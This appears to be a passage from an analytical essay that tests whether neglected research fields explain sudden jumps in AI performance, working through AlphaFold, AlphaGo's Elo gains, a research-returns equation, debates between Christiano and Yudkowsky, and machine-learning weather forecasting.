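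Two years later AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all proteins and 87.0 on the hardest ones, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) reports that it made the best prediction for 88 of 97 proteins, while the first AlphaFold did so for about a third. Its typical error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

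The best score on the hardest proteins rose from about 58 to 87 in two years, a gain that would have taken nearly six years at the earlier rate. That is a jump of about four years, although this is rough because the earlier score is a mean and the later one a median. If the trend includes the ten flat years, the past rate falls to about 1.4 points a year and the jump grows to roughly 18 years. In 2018, AlQuraishi expected scores above 90 for most proteins to take another ten years, so they came about eight years earlier than he forecast.

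### Hundreds of academics and a small team

AlQuraishi estimated that dozens of academic groups, with researchers probably in the low hundreds, were working on protein structure prediction in 2018. Some had been doing so for decades. The number of entries in the CASP contest, 146 in 2020, is a poor guide to how many groups were working on it. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (2021) explains that CASP accepts predictions from both people and automatic servers, and one laboratory can enter both.

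He put DeepMind's team at about ten. The paper on its 2018 entry, Senior, Evans and colleagues' *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, has 19 authors, and the AlphaFold 2 paper has 34. One of the 19 is David Jones, a university researcher who had helped develop the evolutionary method, so DeepMind's effort wasn't completely separate from academic work.

Suppose the academic field had 150 researchers for 25 years, or 3,750 researcher-years. DeepMind spent four years on AlphaFold. Even if all 34 authors had worked on it full time throughout, they would have added 136 researcher-years, less than 4% of the earlier total. They would have increased the workforce in each of those years by less than a quarter. Unless progress is extraordinarily sensitive to the number of researchers, the quantitative version of the neglect explanation, measured by headcount, can't account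 for AlphaFold 2.

DeepMind's share is even smaller if we include the work behind the training data. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined and made public. If each had taken one person six months, the structures alone would have taken 85,000 researcher-years.

But AlQuraishi thought the field lacked resources. He contrasted protein folding, a central problem of biochemistry, with Go, which had a handful of researchers and no direct applications, and asked how such an important problem could be "so badly neglected". He was especially harsh about drug companies, which in his view had spent virtually nothing on protein folding although it was much closer to their business than to Google's. To show how odd this was, he imagined a drug company suddenly beating everyone at image recognition because no technology company had invested in it.

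His other explanation was engineering. Academic laboratories had almost no research engineers on competitive salaries, and much of AlphaFold's success probably came from the team's ability to train large systems, which he saw as mainly a software problem. He attributed about half of the 2018 improvement to a few simple ideas and the rest to sophisticated engineering of the neural network.

The academics were also badly coordinated. Groups guarded their discoveries until each contest ended, so they learned from one another only every two years. Jinbo Xu's group had a better way of predicting distances within a protein, and Yang Zhang's had better software for turning such predictions into a shape. AlQuraishi thought together they knew enough to build something that might have rivalled the first AlphaFold.

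Benjamin Jones's model of bottlenecks shows how a small team could overtake a crowded field like this. Suppose that research consists of two equally important tasks, having ideas and engineering them, and that output is the harmonic mean of the effort on each, one of the cases his model covers. A field with 100 units of effort on ideas and 2 on engineering has an output of about 3.9. If a newcomer adds 18 units of engineering, total effort grows by about 18% and output rises more than eightfold, to about 33.

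These numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones for protein folding. Without a record of how much engineering work went into the field before 2018, anyone defending the neglect explanation can choose a figure that supports it.

The verdict on the field in 2018 therefore depends on the measure:

| Measure | Academic field | DeepMind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Low hundreds, in dozens of groups | About 10 in 2018; 34 authors in 2021 | Crowded |
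| Accumulated work | Decades | Four years | Crowded |
| Money | No known total; almost nothing from drug companies | Unpublished | Neglected for its importance, in AlQuraishi's view |
| Compute | Considerable in total, but split among groups | 128 chip cores for about 11 days in a single training run | Unclear |
| Engineering | Almost no professional research engineers | A full-time professional team | Neglected |

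Compute is an unclear measure of neglect partly because people disagree about what counts as a lot. DeepMind described the compute used to train its system as relatively modest compared with other leading AI systems. AlQuraishi thought it was a lot by academic standards, though not surprising for this sort of problem. He was more puzzled that the system needed 5 to 40 graphics processors for hours or days to make predictions for each protein. That much compute turned out not to be essential, since by the following summer Jumper and colleagues could predict a medium-sized protein's structure in about a minute on one processor.

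### The second leap and the academic recovery

In 2018 AlQuraishi suspected that people were leaving the contest too optimistic. He wrote that DeepMind could join the field for the first time only once, and that the benefit of its excellent engineering might not recur. Someone who attributed the first AlphaFold to neglect would naturally have expected the same, since by then a large laboratory had joined the field.

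Instead, AlphaFold 2's leap was bigger than the first AlphaFold's. Judging by the author lists, DeepMind's team had less than doubled, so it is hard to attribute AlphaFold 2 to many new people. Jumper and colleagues describe it as a completely different model from the 2018 system, with several new methods. Accumulated engineering may explain some of the leap, since it had at least doubled: DeepMind had been working on proteins for only about two years before the first contest and for four by the second. But a doubling is much less than the increase in Go.

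In 2020, AlQuraishi asked why DeepMind had succeeded and not a university. He put the talent and dedication of the particular people first, followed by organisation and then resources. DeepMind's researchers were experienced professionals with few administrative duties who all worked towards one goal, whereas students and postdocs come and go and have to build individual reputations. Organisation could count as engineering effort that the field had lacked. Talent fits the neglect explanation less well, because hundreds of specialists had already been working on the problem.

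Academics recovered quickly after both contests. In 2018 DeepMind explained its method in enough detail for other groups to reproduce the results, and before the next contest academic researchers had published trRosetta, a system very similar to the first AlphaFold. In 2020 DeepMind revealed much less, and protein researchers at Oxford warned on their blog, Blopig, that the full details might take more than a year to appear. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second, built RoseTTAFold from the outline DeepMind had presented. It published the system in July 2021, on the same day as DeepMind's paper and less than eight months after the contest results. RoseTTAFold was almost as accurate as AlphaFold 2. In 2022 a team that included AlQuraishi released OpenFold, which was as accurate as AlphaFold 2 and could be retrained by other researchers, but by then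 the team had DeepMind's full description and code to work from.

Academics recovered faster than one might have expected if they had lacked only engineers, which suggests that they had also been missing the knowledge of what to build. But reproducing a design takes much less engineering than finding it. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind would probably not have found even the simple ideas behind the first AlphaFold without the people and computers to try many alternatives quickly. Baker's laboratory did not have to repeat all of that search, so its speed in 2021 is weak evidence of whether academics had enough engineers in 2018.

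Whether drug companies had neglected the problem depends on what a solution was worth to them. AlQuraishi criticized the companies, but in 2020 he thought AlphaFold 2 would most likely not change drug discovery in the short term, because most of the cost comes at later stages. That fits Christiano's guess that the program was worth little commercially. Its scientific value was greater, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Since the prohibitive version is about measures people pay for, AlphaFold 2 is at most a weak counterexample to it, even if the field is considered crowded because of the number of people working in it.

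## How large a gain extra effort should bring, worked through for Go

Go is an easier case than protein folding because the field was short of effort by every measure before DeepMind arrived. But we can't infer from neglect alone how much a new laboratory should improve a field. If twenty people take over from one, progress might be twenty times as fast, four times as fast, or hardly any faster because most of them try the same things. Almost any jump would fit one of these possibilities. The neglect explanation excludes outcomes only once its defenders commit to a returns curve, which specifies how much progress a given increase in effort should bring.

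### The research equation

Economists who study research usually write the returns curve like this:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is a field's level of performance, and its growth rate is the proportion by which it rises each year. R is the research effort per year, in whatever input measure one has chosen, and θ is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ is the discount for duplicated work that Erdil and colleagues used. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and if it is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the effort. The exponent β describes rising difficulty. If β is zero, constant effort produces constant growth. If β is positive, each advance makes the next one harder, and a field must keep increasing its effort to maintain its pace.

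For a game, A can be the odds of beating some fixed opponent. Every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten, so when A grows at a constant rate, Elo ratings rise in a straight line. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) followed a post that used the straight line in computer chess to argue that exponential growth in computing and algorithms can bring less than exponential improvement in performance. Some readers replied that a steady gain in Elo is an exponential gain in quality. srconstantin's *performance trends in ai* (2017) made the same conversion between Elo and odds.

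Both descriptions fit the same games, but the value of β depends on which one a researcher uses. Grace (2013) pointed out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure. A researcher therefore has to convert a β estimated on one scale before applying it to another.

### Steeper lines and sudden steps

Extra effort changes the speed of progress at once, but it changes the level only gradually. If a laboratory multiplies its effort by 16 in a field that gains 200 Elo points a year, and λ is 0.5, progress runs four times as fast (√16 = 4). After a month, the best program has gained about 67 points instead of 17. On a monthly graph, the record bends upward without a step.

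A step appears if something hides the results in between. If the laboratory publishes nothing for 18 months, outsiders see 1,200 points arrive in a day. That is six years of progress in a year and a half, or a jump of 4.5 years. More generally, if a project multiplies effort by m and works unseen for u years, and β is close to zero, then

jump in years = u × (m^λ − 1)

Neglect alone therefore predicts a bend in the performance curve, and a jump only if the laboratory keeps its intermediate results secret. It also predicts that the laboratory's private records will show fairly steady improvement. If they show one enormous gain in a single week, a particular discovery probably mattered more than the amount of effort.

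Rare measurement has the same effect as secrecy. The Ing Cup, a computer Go contest that ran until 2000, let each year's winner play strong teenagers who gave it a handicap, which in Go means free moves at the start. According to Grace, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change over another three years. Part of that unevenness arose because the contest recorded progress only in steps of two stones.

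Changes in testing conditions can also produce a step. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings show all the progress of 2007–2012 in a single leap at the end of 2008. The association moved to much faster computers at about the time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace found that the average program gained 120 points from the faster computers, and that other rating lists, which kept their hardware, showed a smaller leap at the same time.

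Extra effort generally makes performance improve faster rather than jump, but computing power is a partial exception. A Go program plays better as soon as it can examine more positions, so a company that buys a hundred times as many chips gets an immediate jump in performance without doing any research.

### Go before DeepMind

In her 2013 study, the best available account of the old trend, Grace concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a grade of playing strength) a year for three decades. Zen, which played regularly against people on the KGS Go server, improved by close to one grade a year from 2009. The earlier data are worse. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned her that programs seldom entered human tournaments before they began to play on KGS, so few had proper ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*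 repeats his warning.

She also estimated how much of the progress came from faster computers. In tests of the programs MoGo and FatMan, each doubling of computation added around 100 Elo points, but less at higher levels. A program therefore beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time. She judged that hardware accounted for about half of all progress in Go. If the old rate was 200 points a year, better programming contributed only about 100 of them, and that is the part additional researchers could have affected.

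Very few people were writing Go programs. Grace listed nine programs by individuals or pairs, including Zen and Crazy Stone, and five by university groups. She noted that such a list is hard to turn into a measure of effort, because even for a one-person project, nobody knows how many hours that person worked or how many ideas came from others.

### How much stronger DeepMind's programs were

DeepMind produced four main versions of its program in two years and later named the first two after the players they had beaten, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against top professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero, announced that October, learned entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) rated all four in a single tournament. A chart from DeepMind (2017) puts Crazy Stone, one of the strongest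 earlier programs, at about 1,900 points.

The table compares these ratings with an old rate of 200 points a year. It dates Crazy Stone's level to 2012, as Christiano did when he compared DeepMind's programs with that year's.

| Program | Date | Elo | Gain | Years of progress at the old rate | Years taken | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2012 | about 1,900 | | | | |
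| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,244 | 6.2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The four jumps add up to about 11 years, but none reaches the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial. If DeepMind had kept everything secret until October 2017, the same work would have counted as one substantial jump. The version that shocked people, AlphaGo Fan, was only about three years ahead of the trend. Most of the lead came over the following two years, and about half of the total came after the program had beaten Lee Sedol.

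The total lead also depends on the starting date. Silver and colleagues ran their first tournament in 2015, against what they called the strongest commercial programs. If the Crazy Stone they tested had only just reached 1,900, three of the five years no longer count and the total lead grows to about 14 years.

### Hardware and design

Some of AlphaGo Fan's lead came from its computers. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui. That is about nine doublings, which would add 900 points at 100 points each, but this is surely too high because each further doubling adds less. In DeepMind's own comparison, the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines had 22 times as many graphics chips as the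 single-machine version and won 77% of the games between them. That corresponds to a lead of about 210 points, or less than 50 for each doubling.

Hardware explains even less of the later gains. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 of Google's TPU chips. AlphaGo Zero ran on only four, though these may have been newer and faster, and it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none.

More computing could not have brought the old programs to this level either. If each doubling of computing adds 100 points, closing the 3,285-point gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Zero would take about 33 doublings, or more than eight billion times as much computing. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) guess that an earlier DeepMind system, which had learned to play Atari games, could easily have needed a thousand or more times as much computing as AlphaGo to reach the same level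 at Go.

In both papers, DeepMind also tested parts of the design separately. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. Without looking ahead, the first network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program. The best earlier network of this kind had won 11%, a difference of about 660 Elo points, and it was less than a year old when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

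For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues compared the new network design with the old one on the same training data. Switching to a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 points. Merging the two networks into one added around another 600. Together, these changes equalled six years of progress at the old rate. The gains might have been smaller in a weaker program, because the test used AlphaGo Zero's search and games. Residual networks also came from research on image recognition, so counting only the people working on Go would leave out the effort that produced them.

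### From five years to ten in one conversation

Christiano estimated DeepMind's lead twice on 21 September 2021, during the conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, first by counting stones. Programs had gained about one stone a year and had reached roughly the fourth or fifth amateur grade by 2012. AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger about four years later, with one stone due to better hardware, so he saw little departure from the trend. The best later program gained about eight more stones. (He called it AlphaZero, but the ratings he cited were those of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.) That put DeepMind 7 to 10 stones ahead. He attributed about three of those stones to computing and calculated a lead of six years, then settled on five because he thought DeepMind's rating method exaggerated the margin.

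Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a unit of progress. He asked what a graph of chess progress would look like measured in pawn handicaps, and worried that somebody had "found a hindsightful metric that made things look predictable again". He thought Elo was the obvious measure. He also doubted that programs had played at the fifth amateur grade in 2012, except perhaps under narrow conditions such as particular time limits. The claim of eight stones astonished him, because he would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player couldn't beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine.

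Christiano and Yudkowsky meant different things by "stone". Christiano meant a fixed number of Elo points, the gap that corresponds to one handicap stone between amateurs, which DeepMind put at about 230. He was not claiming that AlphaGo Zero could give AlphaGo eight free moves and still win. Yudkowsky accepted this.

DeepMind's handicap games offer a rough check on the conversion. Silver and colleagues report that single-machine AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four stones. At 230 points a stone, that implies a lead of about 1,130 points (4 × 230, plus 210 for the winning rate). The ratings in the table imply a lead of about 1,030 once we subtract 210 for the larger cluster. The two scales therefore agree fairly well at AlphaGo's level, but this doesn't show that they agree for AlphaGo Zero, which is rated 2,000 points higher.

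Christiano then did the calculation again in Elo. He took the old rate to be about 200 points a year and AlphaGo Zero's lead over the 2012 programs to be about 3,200:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

He attributed at least two of the 11 years to the hardware the program played on. He subtracted more because ratings based on games against related programs exaggerate differences at the top. That left seven to nine years. In a note added to the same message, he said his best guess was probably ten years, which he agreed was a lot more than five. He also said he had understated how much of the gap was in reaching Lee Sedol's level.

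The estimate doubled within hours, although there were no new games. By his own figures the excess was 2,200 points, or between nine and ten stones. That is near the top of his original range, so the change of unit did little by itself. The second estimate is higher because he started from there and subtracted less for hardware.

Other reasonable choices matter as much. Grace's one stone a year is 230 points by DeepMind's conversion, not 200. At that rate, 3,200 points are about 14 years of progress, and the lead before corrections falls from 11 years to nine. Whatever rate is used, the old trend comes mostly from games against people, and DeepMind's ratings come largely from games between programs. If ratings from games between programs are inflated, dividing them by the old trend overstates the jump by an unknown amount.

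Yudkowsky's suspicion was reasonable but missed its target here. Christiano's switch to the measure Yudkowsky preferred made the jump bigger, and he reported it.

### How much the added effort can explain

We can use the research equation to estimate how much of this lead the extra people could have produced. A University of Alberta timeline lists the DeepMind researchers' first paper on predicting Go moves in December 2014, so we suppose that the project ran for three years up to October 2017. It gained about 3,300 points. If we subtract 400 for the larger computers, following Christiano's two years, and 300 for three years of ordinary chip improvement, 2,600 points remain for better programming, or almost 900 a year. The old field had gained about 100 a year this way, so DeepMind made programming progress about nine times as fast.

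The AlphaGo paper had 20 authors. Eight worked on the search and 12 on the neural networks, with some overlap, and several others mainly managed or advised. The AlphaGo Zero paper had 17, including Fan Hui. Whether this was a large increase depends on the comparison. Twenty people are a twentyfold increase over a lone programmer like Zen's. But if the fourteen teams on Grace's list amounted to ten full-time researchers, which is only a guess, DeepMind only tripled the size of the field.

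The table shows how much faster progress should become in each case if β is zero, meaning that Go did not get harder as programs improved. The last column gives the increase in effort that would make progress nine times as fast.

| λ | Speed with 3 times the effort | Speed with 20 times the effort | Effort needed for 9 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 20 times | 9 times |
| 0.7 | 2.2 times | 8.1 times | 23 times |
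| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 4.5 times | 81 times |
| 0.4 | 1.6 times | 3.3 times | 243 times |

If DeepMind only tripled the effort, no value of λ up to 1 comes close to explaining how fast it progressed. The number of people can explain the whole gain only if the right comparison is with a lone programmer and λ is at least about 0.73. If λ is 0.4, as Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish, a twentyfold increase in people explains about 1,000 of the 2,600 points.

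The lone programmer is the right comparison if the old teams worked separately, since each then had to find everything for itself. But the teams shared some ideas, and the strongest programs all used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had spread from published research. Commercial programs like Zen did not publish their code, however, so some duplication was inevitable. The true multiple is probably between 3 and 20, which isn't enough at the lower values of λ.

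A defender of the neglect explanation can fairly reply that people were only part of the effort. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, DeepMind trained the network that judged positions for a week on 50 graphics chips, which would have taken a single chip nearly a year. AlphaGo Zero's final training run took 40 days and included 29 million games. If R measures computing for experiments, a 243-fold increase over a hobbyist with one machine is quite plausible, and even λ = 0.4 is high enough. Erdil and colleagues measured the effort put into Stockfish by the number of tests completed, so their λ may suit a count of experiments better than a count of people.

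This reply might be right, but it makes the explanation harder to test. A twentyfold increase in people and a several-hundredfold increase in computing both fairly describe what DeepMind did, but they lead to very different predictions.

### Allowing for rising difficulty

If Go became harder as programs improved, DeepMind needed still more effort. One way to estimate β is to look at fields where progress stayed steady while effort grew. In such a field the added effort must have just offset the rising difficulty, so

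β ÷ λ = log(growth in effort) ÷ log(growth in performance)

Computer chips are the best-known example. Hernandez and Brown quote Bloom and colleagues' finding that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over that time, the number of researchers needed doubled just over four times while density doubled about 20 times, a ratio of about 0.2.

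Hernandez and Brown's figures allow a cruder estimate for software. They found that the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 25-fold between 2012 and 2018, at a fairly regular pace, while private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion to $40 billion. If that investment is used as a measure of research effort, the ratio is about 0.5, which would mean that difficulty rose faster than it did for chips. But this figure deserves little confidence, because much of the money paid for things other than research and little of it went into image recognition.

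Go's history suggests a much lower number. Thirty years at 230 points a year is 6,900 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 10^17. Even if effort had grown tenfold (10^1) over those years, the ratio of the exponents would be only 1/17, or about 0.06. Part of that progress came from hardware and the early ratings are unreliable, but Go was apparently not becoming much harder.

To find how much more effort DeepMind would have needed, we can solve the research equation for three years of constant effort. With λ at 1, the answer is nine times the old effort if β is zero, about 14 times if β is 0.06, and about 55 times if β is 0.2. An observer in 2014 who used the chip industry's β would have concluded that a team of 20 couldn't do what DeepMind did. One who relied on the history of Go would have thought it barely possible, if λ was close to 1.

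Most other published figures on software describe only the pace of progress, not what would have happened with twice as many researchers. For example, Grace found that, across the areas she studied, better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware. Hernandez and Brown calculated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level about a year later with an eighth of the training computation. They warn against comparing this directly with the record of a whole scientific community, because it was largely the work of one research group over a short time.

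### The missing number

Nobody has a value of λ for Go over the range between a single programmer and a large laboratory. Christiano recognised this gap but thought that most reasonable curves would have given roughly the right forecast for AlphaGo Zero.

The figures above don't support that confidence. Suppose a forecaster in 2014 had known exactly how many people DeepMind would assign and how much hardware it would use, and had assumed that β was zero. Their three-year forecast could have been anywhere from a gain of about 1,200 points, with three times the effort and λ at 0.4, to about 6,700, with 20 times the effort and λ at 1. The actual gain of 3,300 is well inside that range, but so are gains too small for AlphaGo to reach Lee Sedol's level and gains twice as large as the real one.

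One also cannot calculate λ from AlphaGo and then use it to show that effort explains AlphaGo, because the fit would be guaranteed. The estimate would have to come from other Go projects of different sizes, ideally with records of the hours and computing they used. The little evidence of this kind gives little support to a high λ. Zen and Crazy Stone, each the work of one or two people, were the strongest commercial programs before DeepMind entered the field, and in Silver and colleagues' tournament they were well ahead of Fuego, which came from a university group. Among teams of that size, then, having more people did not reliably produce a stronger program, though perhaps the academics had less time for Go or cared more about publishing than winning.

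## Whether a jump can always be relabelled afterwards

To say whether a jump fits the neglect explanation, people have to choose a field boundary, an input measure, a performance measure, a time window and a baseline, in addition to the returns curve. Each of these five usually has several defensible options, and people can choose among them after they know the result, as they can with the curve.

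The field boundary is the decision about which work counts as effort on the same problem. AlphaGo's field is tiny if it is computer Go and huge if it is deep learning. The choice of input measure decided whether protein folding looked crowded. The performance measure matters because few scores have natural units. On a test of 300 problems, a program that acquires a single missing skill might suddenly solve 60 similar ones, raising its score by 20 percentage points. The time window is the stretch of past results that someone treats as the trend. The baseline is the earlier system used for comparison, which could be the best on any hardware, the best on equal hardware, or the best designed for the same conditions.

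Christiano faced several of these choices later in the 2021 discussions, when the group considered EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. He did not think it falsified his view. He asked whether the earlier program MuZero had been designed to learn from so little data, which he doubted. He also asked how quickly scores had risen in the two years or so that people had studied the problem, and how much work they had done. These are sensible questions about the baseline, the window and the input, but nobody had agreed on the answers before the result came in, so each side could later choose the answers that suited it.

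In an invented example, 1,000 researchers work on software that reads handwriting, ten of them on eighteenth-century letters. The best score on a test of such letters rose from 40 to 60 between 2014 and 2024, and 16 of those 20 points came after 2020. A company then puts 50 people to work on old letters. A year later its program scores 84, a gain of 24 points.

If progress is proportional to the number of people, the gain that the quantitative version predicts for that year depends on two choices:

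| Field boundary | Trend since 2014 (2 points a year) | Trend since 2020 (4 points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All handwriting (1,000 people become 1,050) | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Old letters (10 people become 60) | 12 points | 24 points |

Without breaking any rule, a critic can choose the top left cell, where the gain is eleven times too large, and declare the explanation refuted, while a defender can choose the bottom right cell, where the gain matches the prediction exactly. The defender needs both the wide boundary and the longer trend to get that match. The longer trend with the narrow boundary predicts only half the gain, and the wide boundary with the shorter trend predicts less than a fifth.

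### An uncrowded Technology X

A commenter on the published exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano questioned how the boundary of a field is drawn. Small startups sometimes beat large companies at something very profitable. A defender of Christiano's view can reply that the field was uncrowded because only the startup was working on its particular problem. The commenter asked why the boundary should go around that problem and not around software in general. Similarly, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count.

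The commenter then imagined that a small group invents a "Technology X" that suddenly leads to AI that transforms the world. A defender could still say afterwards that few people had been working on Technology X, even though many had been working on AI. It doesn't help much to reply that such an AI would have to be good at science, and that many people already build AI for science, because this treats scientific AI as the relevant field without explaining why.

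Christiano's response largely rules out this relabelling. He said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at a task people care a lot about, even a task as broad as making money. On that account the task defines the field, whichever technique wins, so Technology X would count against him. He allowed that such jumps sometimes happen but thought they made up a minority of progress. He guessed that big jumps account for about 10% of algorithmic progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale. He added that the share would be lower under a stricter standard of what people care about. A critic who found a share of 30% might therefore be told that the standard was too loose.

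Another commenter thought the startup example was misleading because it considered only the winners. Something would be wrong with Christiano's model if startups as a group earned returns of 100% while the rest of the economy earned 5%, but if they earned 10% with the failures included, they would look like an ordinary risky investment. For example, if 100 startups spend $10 million each, and 99 fail while the last one sells for $1.1 billion, the group has earned 10%.

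The original commenter correctly answered that progress can be smooth on average and still be abrupt in a particular case. The successful startup in the example may have changed its industry in a month, and an investor's average return would not reveal it. Counting the failures is more useful for judging how crowded the field was. If all 100 startups were attempting the same thing, the winner did not have an uncrowded niche. If each was attempting something different, there were 100 neglected niches, and 99 of them produced no jump. Anyone who attributes the one success to neglect also has to report the other 99.

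A third commenter questioned whether sensitivity to the field's boundary was a problem, since progress in a narrow field should look jumpier. In a broad field, sudden gains in one part average out with slow progress elsewhere. If transport consists of 20 equally important technologies and one of them leaps ahead by 20 years, transport as a whole advances by only one extra year.

The original commenter accepted this but asked how to weight the parts. If the technology that leaps accounts for half of transport's value, transport as a whole advances by ten years rather than one. The Manhattan Project might be a small jump in an average over all military technologies, yet its effects were enormous. Averaging explains why whether something counts as a jump depends on how broadly the category is defined, but it doesn't settle how broad the category should be.

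It does suggest a rule that weakens the Technology X story, which is that effort and performance should be measured within the same boundary. The imagined defender counts only the few people working on Technology X, but measures the jump against the record of AI as a whole. If both are measured for Technology X alone, there is no earlier record from which to jump. If both are measured for all of AI, many people are working in the field, so the jump counts against the prohibitive version.

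Christiano's other reply extended his point that new techniques start out badly and attract money as they improve. He said that nobody in a small field may notice a new technique until it pulls ahead, but in a big field people notice earlier. Well before the new technique overtakes the established one, they invest a significant fraction of what the established one receives. Outsiders can then watch two continuous curves and estimate when they will meet. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. A commenter objected that poor early cars attracted little money compared with horses, which left more room for a sudden improvement when investors switched. One can check this disagreement by looking at how good the new approach was before it overtook the old one and how much money it had.

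### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a good test because it is crowded by almost any measure and governments pay for accuracy. The established method divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations that govern air and moisture. Forecasts made this way have improved slowly and steadily. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015), Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet put the gain at about one day per decade, meaning that a six-day forecast becomes as accurate as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. In 2020 the British government announced £1.2 billion for the Met Office's supercomputing, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) signed a contract worth over €80 million for a new supercomputer.

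Machine-learning models instead learn from past weather records how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Few specialists expected them to replace physics-based models soon. In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (2021), Schultz and colleagues thought physics-based models might become obsolete one day, but only after several fundamental breakthroughs.

In February 2022 Ryan Keisler, working alone, published an AI weather model roughly comparable to the leading physics-based ones on some coarse measures. In November six researchers at Huawei released Pangu-Weather, which overtook ECMWF's physics model on a standard test. The test is to predict the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about five and a half kilometres up. Five days ahead, Pangu-Weather's typical error was about 30 metres, against 34 for ECMWF's model. Its final training runs used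 192 graphics processors for 16 days on each of four networks, or about 295,000 processor-hours. At two dollars an hour, that would cost about $600,000, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

Christiano's account holds up fairly well on whether outsiders could have predicted this. On the same measure, a model by Weyn and colleagues had an error of about 62 metres in March 2020, and Rasp and Thuerey reduced this to 51 metres that August. FourCastNet, from a team led by the chip company NVIDIA, reached 47 metres in February 2022. A straight line from the first of these results to the last would have had machine learning catching the physics model around October 2023, eleven months after it actually did. The new approach had started out much worse, as Christiano said it would, and its improvement was public.

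His account fits the funding evidence less well. Machine-learning forecasts came from single researchers and small teams, and nothing suggests that they had a significant fraction of the budget for physics-based forecasting before their forecasts overtook the physics-based ones. Large forecasting centres invested in machine learning mainly afterwards. ECMWF built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and put it into daily use in February 2025. That July, it added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). By May 2026 it had upgraded both versions and, by its own account, stopped running the experimental models it had taken from outside.

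Operational results confirm the gains. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that AIFS beats the physics model on most measures, with errors typically 5–15% smaller in the medium range. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. It places tropical cyclones more accurately but tends to make them too weak. The physics model still has a finer grid, with points about 9 kilometres apart compared with 31 for AIFS, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls it indispensable for detailed forecasts. An upgrade to the physics model in November 2024 brought the largest gain in its upper-air ensemble scores since 2011, though only of several percent.

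Whether this was a jump depends on whether we measure accuracy or cost. Pangu-Weather's forecasts were typically as accurate as physics-based forecasts that looked 10 to 15 hours less far ahead. At a gain of one day per decade, that is four to six years of progress, about half of what AI Impacts calls substantial. This may overstate the gain, because the test started the model from a reconstruction of past weather that forecasters would not have had at the time. The accuracy gain therefore does not refute the prohibitive version. But a forecast takes one graphics processor less than a minute, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, and uses a tiny fraction of the energy of the physics model. A fall that large in the cost of running a forecast would probably be a very large jump, and people certainly pay that cost.

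The choice of baseline can also create a jump. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the second version of the single-forecast AIFS gained three days of skill at heights of roughly 16 to 20 kilometres. That would be thirty years of progress at a day per decade, but the gain is measured against the first version of AIFS rather than the best forecast available. ECMWF found that the ensemble version of AIFS had been worse than the physics model at predicting temperature at these heights.

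The quantitative version is harder to defend. Six people added almost nothing to the effort that meteorologists had put in over decades, yet they gained four to six years. A defender could count machine-learning forecasting as a separate, neglected field, which is natural in some ways because the methods and the people were different. But that count would leave out the work on physics, which is most of the work the result depends on. Pangu-Weather was trained on 39 years of weather that ECMWF had reconstructed with its physics model, and AIFS still begins each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that the physics-based system produces. Clare and colleagues found that when ECMWF changed how it made that estimate, the first AIFS version's errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20%, and the team had to train the new version on the changed data.

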